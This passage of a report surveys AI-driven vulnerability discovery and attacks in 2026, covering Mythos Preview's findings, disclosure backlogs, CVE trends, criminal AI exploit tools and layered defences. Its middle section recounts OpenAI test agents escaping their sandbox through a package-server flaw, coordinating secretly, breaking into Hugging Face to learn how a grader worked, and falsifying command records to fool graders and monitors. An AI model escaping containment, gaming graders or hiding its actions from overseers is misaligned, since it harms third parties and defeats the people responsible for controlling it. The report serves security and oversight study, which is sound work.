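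The Linux kernel held up better. The model found flaws there that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it failed to exploit any of them after several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. The model did write nearly a dozen exploits that combined two to four flaws to give an ordinary user full control, but an attacker would first need an account or some other foothold on the machine to use them.

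### What a finding costs

The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. It found the crash flaw and several dozen other issues. If there were about 40 findings in all, they cost an average of less than $500 each. The run that found the crash flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, the video library, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws.

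An average cost per finding is a poor guide to the cost of a useful attack. Someone who wanted to take control of OpenBSD machines would have spent the $20,000 and found only a way to crash them. The figures also exclude the work of checking a finding, reporting it and writing a fix. That work now limits defenders' progress more than the cost of searching does.

### How many of the findings are real

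Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects (*Project Glasswing: An initial update*). The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. If the rest are confirmed at the same rate, the total will be almost 3,900 high or critical flaws.

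This check is good evidence that the model rarely invents flaws, even though Anthropic hired the firms. But Anthropic (2026) explains on its public dashboard that the figure for "real" flaws includes ones that somebody had already reported and ones that the developers are unlikely to fix, for example because the program rarely runs the affected code.

Severity estimates vary more, depending on who makes them. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. In the May check, the firms rated only 69% of the confirmed flaws as high or critical, although the model had rated all of them that way. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both the model and the developers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, and the developers only 51.3%. Developers know best how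 people use their software, but they may also prefer lower ratings when they have too many reports to handle.

Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, also found that Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 fixed flaws while the detailed list behind it showed 202. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already found something "fishy" about the data in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that developers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has since published details of many more findings. For the others it publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, which will let outsiders check later that the company hasn't changed its account but can't show whether the flaw matters.

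### Firefox and curl

Firefox is one of the most favourable examples. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier model Opus 4.6. According to Ben Asher and colleagues, the 14 high-severity flaws from the earlier search equalled almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed in 2025. Anthropic doesn't break down the 271 by severity, so they may not represent a tenfold gain in security.

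The developers of curl, a small program that billions of devices use to transfer data, had a much worse start. During 2025 they received a flood of AI-written reports, most of them wrong. According to Lbath and colleagues, about 5% of that year's reports proved to be real vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer, recalls in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that he closed its reward scheme on 1 February 2026 because of the junk reports. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk from around that time in which he still said that AI tools sometimes found flaws that other tools had missed.

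The quality of the reports then improved quickly. Stenberg later wrote that the nonsense had practically disappeared since the spring, and that a high volume of good reports was a harder problem. According to *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of his April post, the confirmed share had recovered to 15% or 16% and curl was on course to publish a record of nearly 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By November the project had confirmed 81.

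Few of these flaws were dangerous. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in May that every curl flaw of the last few years had been low or medium severity, and that the last high-severity one dated from October 2023. This may be because curl was already in good condition after almost 30 years of work by Stenberg's team.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the flaw it described.

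These results help explain how Anthropic and its critics can both be right. The scanner found a real fault in 41 of the 45 cases, or 91%, close to the 90.6% from the outside check. But only 11% of the reports described something that curl's developers considered a security problem. The two samples differ, since the outside firms looked at findings that the model had rated as serious, and curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. Still, a claim that 90% of an AI's findings are real may include many faults that the software's maintainers don't consider security problems.

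### The growing backlog

Finding flaws has outpaced fixing them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of fixes for 97. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of fixes for 629. The share with a known fix had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to 4,500.

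Many more flaws had not reached the developers. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates by November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw as a candidate before anyone has checked it. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, but had passed on only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws to developers. The other 4,100 or so include some that the developers already knew about. Anthropic says it and the firms lack the capacity to report the confirmed flaws faster, and some developers have asked it to slow down.

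Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes by the share of their reports that led to fixes. Syzbot is an older automated system that tests the Linux kernel with unexpected input, much as OSS-Fuzz tests other projects. Patch the Planet is a recent AI-based programme from the security company Trail of Bits.

| Programme | How developers receive the reports | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
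| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Part of their normal testing | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected reports | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after a firm's review | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

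The result for syzbot shows that developers left most bulk reports unfixed even before language models were involved. The 5% fix rate for Anthropic's direct reports is less alarming than it looks, because many were recent, no outside firm had checked them, and most were probably minor. In May the model itself had rated only 175 of 1,129 direct reports as high or critical. Anthropic also misses some fixes that developers make without announcing them.

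Companies that search their own code are better at getting flaws fixed than outside finders are. Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft have all released many times more fixes than before. They employ people who know the code and can change it immediately, whereas an outside finder has to persuade a volunteer to spend time on the problem.

Delay is risky because others may find the same flaw. Garrity counted 18 findings that developers had already fixed before Anthropic reported them. An attacker with a similar model could also have found those flaws first.

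### What the public records show

When a software maker or another authorised organisation discloses a vulnerability, it usually publishes a CVE record, a uniquely numbered entry in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. Lbath and colleagues, of the US standards institute NIST and universities in Grenoble and Maryland, analysed about 304,000 of these records from 2018 to October 2026. Their preprint has not yet gone through peer review, but anyone can check its counts against the public list.

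Organisations published 39,638 vulnerability records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly figure rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. The number of records grew in every class of flaw and at about two thirds of the largest issuers, so a change in one organisation's habits can't explain the increase. But six issuers accounted for two thirds of it, and some of it could be records for bugs that developers used to fix quietly.

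Records that software makers issue for their own products grew by a factor of 2.8, after growing by no more than 1.3 in any year since 2019. Records from third parties, such as independent researchers, grew by a factor of 1.6. This fits Mozilla's experience and suggests that software makers have so far gained the most from AI searches.

The share of records rated high or critical also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. The increase remained when Lbath and colleagues compared the same issuers and the same types of flaw. The disagreement over Anthropic's findings is a reason for some caution, since ratings depend on who makes them, but mostly the same people rated these records as before.

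Between July and October 2026, disclosures of severe flaws at least ten years old ran at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of 2025. Most of this increase followed from the general rise in disclosures, since the share of old flaws among records with a known age grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. The age is known for most flaws in the Linux kernel but for only 2% to 3% of the others, so the result may not hold for software in general, although it agrees with the discoveries in OpenBSD and FreeBSD.

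How much of the increase is due to AI remains uncertain. In 2025, 268 records credited an AI system with the discovery. In the first ten months of 2026, 2,290 did, but these were only 2.4% to 2.8% of all records in each quarter, and their growth accounts for about 4% of the total increase. The true share must be higher, because most records name no tool and more than half name no finder. There is also indirect evidence in the list of credited finders, which grew from 3,987 names to 10,326, with newcomers receiving 70% of the credits, up from 51% a year earlier. One would expect thousands of new finders to appear suddenly if AI had made the work easier, but their appearance doesn't prove that it did.

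### Why the time to fix has barely moved

Lbath and colleagues examined whether so many reports had slowed developers down, using the records of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers and gives them 120 days to release a fix. In a sample of 1,417 cases, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

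This stability is only limited reassurance. A maker with a 120-day deadline may use most of that time however busy it is, so the median would change little until the maker began missing deadlines. The median also covers only fixed flaws, so a growing backlog of unfixed ones would not affect it. None of the sampled cases credits an AI system. The latest quarter had a median of 148 days, the highest in the series, but it covers only six weeks and 28 cases, too few to show a trend.

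Google's Chrome team, which publishes the dates of its fixes, has not slowed down either. It took a median of 50 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023, and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Flaws credited to an AI took 16 to 26 days, perhaps because the reports came with a clear demonstration of the flaw.

All these times end when the developer releases the fix, and owners often take weeks more to install it.

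### Whether attackers have become faster

Published measures of attack speed seem to contradict one another. Lbath and colleagues found no acceleration in the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, to which CISA adds a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Among flaws that reached the list within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed 24% to 30% of each year's flaws on or before the day of the record, again without a trend. Public exploit code appeared slightly later in 2026, a median of 5 days after the record, compared with 1 or 2 days in the preceding years.

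Mandiant's average, by contrast, fell from 63 days after the patch in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days after it in 2023 and 7 days before it in 2025. Most of that fall came before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software, so AI can't have caused it.

Both results can be true because Mandiant uses a mean and the study uses a median. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws five days after the patch, and secretly start exploiting a tenth 115 days before its patch. The mean is then seven days before the patch, while the median is five days after it.

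The measures also start and stop at different events. Mandiant counts from the patch to the first attack it knows of, but the study counts from the CVE record to the day CISA lists the flaw, which may be later than the first attack. The study leaves out flaws that took longer than 90 days to reach the list, so it covers only the quick cases and can't show whether attackers are returning to older flaws sooner.

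Google counts the zero-days that attackers exploited. Its count rose from about 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone. At 11 a month, the yearly total would be 132, well above the 100 it counted in 2023. If zero-days came to light independently at that rate, a month with 22 or more would happen about once in 37 years. But they often come to light together, because investigators who uncover one exploit chain may find several zero-days in it, so the August count may reflect a few large discoveries. Google's count is still the clearest sign in these records that attacks with new flaws may be increasing.

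This increase is consistent with the steady delays the study found, because attackers could exploit more flaws of every kind without changing how long they take to exploit each one. The study's data also ends with CVE records from mid-July, before the jump in August.

Disclosures grew much faster than exploited zero-days. In 2025 there was about one exploited zero-day for every 500 new CVE records, and in 2026 about one for every 800. Most of the newly disclosed flaws therefore seem to have reached developers before any known attack used them.

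### Attacks that nobody has recorded

Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the steady delays. Defenders may have handled more findings at their usual pace. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, or the lists may not capture how they use it. AI models can do more than the records show. Mythos Preview has written browser exploits within hours of a public patch, and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public when each came out.

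A secret exploit does not appear in any of these records until somebody detects it, which can take a long time if the attacker uses it against only a few chosen victims. Flaws in a company's private systems may never receive a CVE record. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems with Mythos Preview, and many of these probably affect nobody else's software.

An older study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before the flaw became public. With that delay, a flaw that an attacker began exploiting in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, would not appear in the records until February 2027.

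## Attacks on real systems by AI agents and by criminals using AI

Investigations of individual attacks can reveal what the vulnerability records miss, such as how fast an intruder moved and when somebody noticed. The most detailed investigations concern a July 2026 attack that no person ordered. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published accounts, and so have three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. The researchers are from METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of AI.

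### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous security work to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could install software through an internal package server running Artifactory. On 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to make the server forward their requests to the internet. The next day, an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the package server instead.

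The agents used the same server to communicate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

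Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because some of the flaws in ExploitGym don't allow a working exploit. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon learned to calculate the secret value that proves success, but they believed that a grader would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked, whereas OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to copy. The attack was probably pointless in either case because, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated values.

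The table lists the main events, with times in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | An agent reaches the internet |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A specially built dataset makes a Hugging Face server reveal its own settings, including more credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
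| 12 July, about 00:00 | An agent gains administrator-level access to view a whole cluster of machines |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Most of the agents stop running |
| 12 July, 22:59 | The remaining agents join a machine to Hugging Face's private network |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out |

The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets. Less than 13 hours after taking over the first server, they had administrator-level control in several clusters. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The agents took 7,677 of these on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds.

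The agents did less damage than their access would have allowed. According to the Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to the tests. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. A malicious intruder could have used the same access to alter the models that other companies download, but Hugging Face found no sign that the agents did this.

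### Where the zero-days mattered

Zero-days were essential to the escape because the agents could reach almost nothing except the package server. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, later credited OpenAI with finding eight separate flaws.

The agents broke into Hugging Face using both leaked credentials and new flaws. The 14 credentials belonged to ordinary users and were already public, but they let the agents upload datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents then exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes those datasets. Once inside, they relied heavily on credentials they found on each machine, much as Volt Typhoon had used an administrator's password to move around.

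Even models that could find new flaws used an N-day when one was available. On 19 July, agents still running at OpenAI found that their machine had a recent, publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. They downloaded the published exploit, adapted it and gained full control of the machine, which let them move to connected systems.

Some defences limited what the agents could reach. One agent obtained a Hugging Face server's temporary credentials, but they let it see only that server, and Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for a wider list of machines and for stored secrets. Other agents found more powerful credentials elsewhere. The agents also took over a customer's program at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a relay, but Modal confirmed that they had not broken the isolation between its customers.

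### Alarms that came before the breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's report that OpenAI missed signs or failed to act on them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

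The next alarm came late on 4 July, when the agents sent so much traffic that the package server failed. Staff investigated and found that agents had used an earlier zero-day to take over the server with administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the vulnerable route and let the tests resume on 7 July. The first agents that Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 that evening, and about three hours later an agent had reached the internet through a different flaw. Blocking one route did little to contain the agents because the server had other vulnerable routes and the agents could keep looking for them.

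Luck helped end the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues had identified as the most important coordinators. The researchers think an outside process shut the agents down, but they don't know which one or why. The remaining agents kept going with the credentials they already had. According to noze, the attackers carried out 3,892 actions on 12 July, about half as many as the day before, and copied source code early on 13 July. Stopping so many agents was therefore not enough while the stolen credentials still worked.

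Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security signals and look for connections between them. The attack happened mostly over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that a slow response was part of the problem. Hugging Face also used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, and estimates that this took hours rather than the usual days. Commercial models refused to process the attackers' commands because the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder, so the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

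OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. By then the agents had attacked OpenAI's systems again. An alert flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 on 19 July. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, and at 15:59 they took full control of the machine hosting the package server. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

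OpenAI now uses AI to monitor its agents' reasoning and says this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but a known attack is easier to recognise than a new one.

### A criminal zero-day developed with AI

Criminals had started using AI to develop zero-day exploits before the Hugging Face incident. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an exploit for a widely used open-source tool that administrators control through a web browser. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. It was the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI.

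An attacker still needed a valid username and password to use the exploit. But with a list of stolen passwords, an attacker could have used it to get into many systems whose owners were relying on the second check. Several criminal groups were planning to use it in a mass attack. By finding the exploit first and working with the tool's maker, Google may have prevented the attack.

The tool's developer had written an exception into the login code that trusted something it should not have. Random testing rarely finds such a mistake because it doesn't cause a crash. A language model can compare what the code is supposed to enforce with the exception that contradicts it.

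Google's evidence that AI was involved is the exploit script itself, which is full of textbook explanations and includes an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for help with the code. Google nevertheless had high confidence that AI had supported both steps. It didn't think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini.

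### Attacks built from patches

Google's next major finding, in November, concerned a system that attacks flaws soon after their makers fix them. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes exploit_agent, which Google discovered on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The system connects several language models, some running locally and others supplied by AI companies. When the maker of a popular web application announces a patch, the system:

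1. compares the code before and after the patch;
2. works out which flaw the patch fixes;
3. writes an exploit;
4. runs it against targets without asking a person.

The server also held stolen data, along with scripts for guessing passwords and keeping control of hacked websites. One script removed the tools that rival attackers had left behind. Comments in the files were in Russian, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

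Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that this was the first case her team had found in which attackers automated everything from discovering the flaw to breaking in. The public evidence doesn't quite establish the last step. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google has not said how many organisations were affected or shown that the system's own exploits obtained the stolen data. The files label the system a pilot. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* says Google distinguished such cases from attacks that need no human at any stage.

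A campaign against PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing, caused more visible harm. Two flaws in it, used together, let an outsider run commands on the print server without logging in. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* cites the security company GreyNoise as saying that the campaign hit hundreds of organisations, starting four days after the flaws became public. The attacker probably used AI to build and test the exploits and to compile a list of targets. Within minutes of first getting in, the attacker became a domain administrator, with control over a Windows network's accounts.

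TechRadar and Information Age date the attacks to August, while Network Security Magazine's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents to Build and Run Exploits* dates them to September. There may have been more than one wave. Four days is far less than organisations usually take to install a full fix. How much of that speed came from AI is less clear, since human attackers have also exploited some flaws within days of disclosure.

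Other attackers use freely available agent software designed for security testing. In November, the FBI issued an alert about one such program, ARTEX, which attackers had been using since at least August against banks, hospitals, government bodies and other organisations. According to Help Net Security, these tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics when a target responds unexpectedly.

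It is much easier to produce an exploit that looks right than one that works, and many AI-written exploits fail. After the maker of PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of faulty exploits appeared online, and defenders had to check each one.

### Why attackers may prefer N-days

The simplest reason is that an N-day takes less work to find, because the patch reveals the flaw, while a search for a zero-day may find nothing useful. A zero-day can also lose most of its value once somebody detects it and the maker releases a patch, whereas an N-day loses little when defenders notice the attack. Using a zero-day on hundreds of organisations at once is therefore wasteful unless the attacker expects to profit quickly.

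Whether an attacker needs a zero-day depends largely on whether they can choose their target. The PaperCut attacker only needed to find organisations that had not yet installed the patch, and there were many four days after disclosure. OpenAI's agents had to get past one particular server and could not move on to an easier one. An attacker who wants the secrets of a well-maintained company is in a similar position and may need a zero-day, but a criminal looking for any victim who will pay usually does not.

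Google's May report suggests that states also value N-days. APT45, a group linked to North Korea, sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly known flaws and test exploits for them. Google thought the group could hardly have built such a large collection of exploits without AI. An attacker with many N-day exploits has a good chance of having one that works on the old software a target still runs.

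But these cases probably exaggerate the preference. Defenders know what an attack on a public flaw looks like, while an attack that uses a secret flaw may go unnoticed for months. Google found exploit_agent only because its operator had left a server exposed. A more careful group with better exploits would be less likely to appear in such reports.

Leaked passwords and unpatched software also help explain why none of these accounts describes an intruder using Spectre. OpenAI's agents found the first Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and could read them without the timing measurements that a Spectre attack requires.

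### Whether speed makes an attack easier to see

Google's November report said that the agent tools attackers currently use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable patterns in network traffic and code. The Hugging Face incident supports this to some extent, because scanning, heavy traffic and unusual account activity each set off an alarm at OpenAI. Elastic, which sells security software, claims its existing rules cover the kinds of behaviour the agents showed at each stage.

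But these attacks are visible in large part because of the number of actions, not their speed. If each action had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of raising an alarm, the 7,677 actions on 11 July would raise about eight alarms, whether they took a day or a month. An attacker who needed only 200 actions would have an 82% chance of raising none. Agents that try every possibility are therefore easy to notice, but a more capable agent that makes fewer mistakes could work fast and still go unnoticed.

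A fast attacker can succeed even if it is detected. If an intruder becomes a domain administrator within minutes, a person who reads the alert half an hour later cannot prevent it. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* relays a May 2026 case in which the security company Sysdig saw an intruder, apparently an AI agent, go from exploiting a known flaw in a programming tool to copying a database in less than an hour. Automatic blocking can react that quickly, but it acts before a person can correct its false alarms.

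In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which an AI agent worked quickly but made frequent errors. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state group that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. At the campaign's peak, the agent made thousands of requests, often several a second. It sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic could see this activity because it ran the model, and it closed the accounts involved.

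Not all agents are noisy. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent had mapped out what it could do and had been somewhat cautious. OpenAI's agents also tried to falsify their records to deceive the grader. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found small, successful falsifications, where the agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing, so neither account explains the difference.

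### Rate limits in the reported attacks

None of these accounts reports that a rate limit stopped an attack. The closest case was a minor one on 10 July, when Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. The agents began looking for ways round the block, and by the next morning they had broken in.

A limit on total activity could have slowed the attack. If Hugging Face had limited the agents to one action a minute in total, their 17,600 actions would have taken twelve days instead of four and a half. But it could not have applied such a limit without first recognising that activity spread over many accounts and machines came from one attacker. The most important steps also needed very few requests. An agent posted Hugging Face's own credentials on the message board less than half an hour after the upload of the specially built dataset.

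A rate limit would probably have kept OpenAI's package server running on 4 July, but the server's failure led staff to discover the break-in. A limit that quietly slows excessive traffic can hide a warning sign, so it should also alert somebody when a user keeps reaching it.

Attackers already spread their traffic to avoid standing out. In the case Sysdig reported, the intruder made requests from 11 IP addresses, all belonging to Cloudflare Workers, using the stolen cloud credentials. This weakens any limit on requests from a single address, and a company that blocked all 11 might also have blocked legitimate programs on the same service.

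Google reports that attackers also get round the usage limits that AI companies place on their customers. Some register accounts automatically and switch between them, while others steal access from paying customers. In one of Mandiant's cases, attackers used leaked credentials to make millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours, an average of more than 20 a second, before somebody revoked the credentials.

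The cost of computing does little to restrain attackers who can charge it to someone else. Some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, and the worst losses reached $1 million. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra attack on the Zero Energy range cost $168, so $100,000 would pay for almost 600 attempts. A cap on the victim's account would have worked well here, because every request counted towards the same bill.

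## What hardening and layered defence have and have not stopped

The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the ones that solved Zero Energy all had to get past several protections. How much each extra protection helps depends mainly on whether the protections tend to fail together.

### How much another layer helps

If three layers of defence fail independently, each against one attack in ten, 0.1% of attacks get through all three. If a shared weakness, such as a stolen administrator's password, also has a 2% chance of opening all three, the share that gets through rises to about 2.1% (2% plus 0.1% of the remaining 98%). Adding a fourth layer with the same failure rate and the same shared weakness would lower this only to 2.01%, while halving the chance of the shared weakness would lower it to 1.1%.

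Few people have measured how independent real layers are. One way to get independence is to run several separately written versions of a program and compare their results. In a benchmark test cited by Lbath and colleagues, three versions written by language models achieved only 43% of the improvement that truly independent versions would have brought.

A small chance of success per attempt adds up over many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A lockout after 10 attempts limits that chance to 1%. The lockout doesn't protect a network that has a shared weakness, because the first attempt is enough to exploit it. If there is a 2% chance that the network has such a weakness, the total risk over 10 attempts is about 3%.

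These figures assume that every failure sends the attacker back to the start, and layers multiply the attacker's work only if that is true. An attacker who can retry one layer without losing progress on the others needs about 10 tries per layer, or 30 in all, instead of 1,000. A lockout after 10 total tries would then leave a 7% chance of success. GPT-5.2 could retry this way when it worked through Heelan's mitigations on a private copy of the program, and so can an intruder with a foothold that nobody has noticed.

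### Friction and barriers

Carlini and colleagues argue that AI changes which layers are worth having. Protections that work mainly through friction "may become considerably weaker" against attackers who use AI, because a model running at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. They say hard barriers remain important, but don't promise that any particular barrier will hold.

Their own results support the claim about friction. Mythos Preview wrote some exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. It built one Linux exploit from a known flaw in half a day for under $1,000, and another in less than a day for under $2,000. A protection that relied on taking up weeks of an expert's time has lost most of its value against such a model. But this applies only to work an attacker can do in private, not to delays the target imposes, such as a lockout.

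The claim about barriers is harder to confirm. One of the two examples given is a rule that memory can hold either data a program may change or code it may run, but never both. The other is KASLR, which randomises the kernel's location in memory. Mythos Preview repeatedly got past KASLR by finding a second flaw. In one case the model didn't need a memory flaw, because the kernel deliberately gave ordinary programs an address that revealed the kernel's location.

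In one of the Linux exploits, a defence worked as designed but covered too little of the kernel to stop the attack. The model used a flaw that let it read kernel memory one byte at a time. Linux checks each copy from the kernel to an ordinary program, and this check would have blocked reads of the records most useful for the attack. The model identified which kinds of memory the check allows and read everything it needed from those, including a crucial address in the scratch space that the kernel was using to serve the model's own request. It then used a separate flaw to take control.

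### Remote and local attacks on Linux

Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel but, after several thousand scans, failed to build a remote exploit from any of them. This is the best evidence for layered defences in Anthropic's report. Mogull (2026), chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote in *Anthropic's Mythos is Here* that "defense in depth held", and thinks years of hardening had made the flaws unexploitable.

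That conclusion goes further than the result. Carlini and colleagues report no comparison with the defences switched off, so it's unclear which defences mattered, or whether some of the flaws would have been useless to an attacker even without them. They also don't say how many of the scans attempted an exploit. The OpenBSD search cost up to $20 a run, and at that price 3,000 runs on Linux would cost $60,000. A government could spend a hundred times as much, and stronger models have appeared since April.

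The same model remotely took over a FreeBSD server through a flaw that neither stack canaries nor kernel randomisation guarded against. The comparison with Linux is rough, because the flaws and systems differ, but it fits Mogull's view that Linux's extra defences made a difference.

The local exploits suggest why the attacker's position matters so much. In one, the model created 256 objects in kernel memory so that one might land next to a page table, then probed them one by one to find out which had. An attacker already running code on the machine can arrange memory, test a guess and see the result. Someone sending packets from outside gets much less feedback, and a wrong guess may crash the machine. The same defences can therefore nearly stop an outsider but only slow someone with an account.

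When Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, rates reported flaws, it considers what an attacker would need to exploit them. It rated one kernel bug as moderate because an attacker would need a local account and a complicated set of conditions, and could at worst crash the kernel. This is reasonable for a single flaw, but a company that leaves local flaws unpatched is relying on attackers not getting an account, and a phished password is often enough to get one.

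### Memory-safe languages

Some defences remove flaws. In C and C++, programmers must ensure that every read and write stays inside the right piece of memory. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java check this automatically, which prevents most overflows and most uses of memory that the program has already freed.

Google's Android is the best-documented case. Lbath and colleagues report that memory flaws made up 76% of vulnerabilities in the Android platform in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025. Growth in other flaws can't explain the whole drop, since they would have had to increase almost thirteenfold. If the number of other flaws stayed the same, memory flaws fell by more than 90%.

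The strong evidence for memory-safe languages concerns new code. Replacing old code is much slower. Language models have so far translated programs of at most a few thousand lines from C into safe Rust, while the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines.

Programs written in memory-safe languages can still contain unsafe code. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in one such program, a virtual machine monitor, which keeps customers apart on a cloud server. Software that controls hardware has to handle raw memory addresses, so these languages let programmers switch off the safety checks in particular places, and the flaw was in one of those places. A malicious customer could have used it to crash the server, but the model couldn't turn it into a full exploit.

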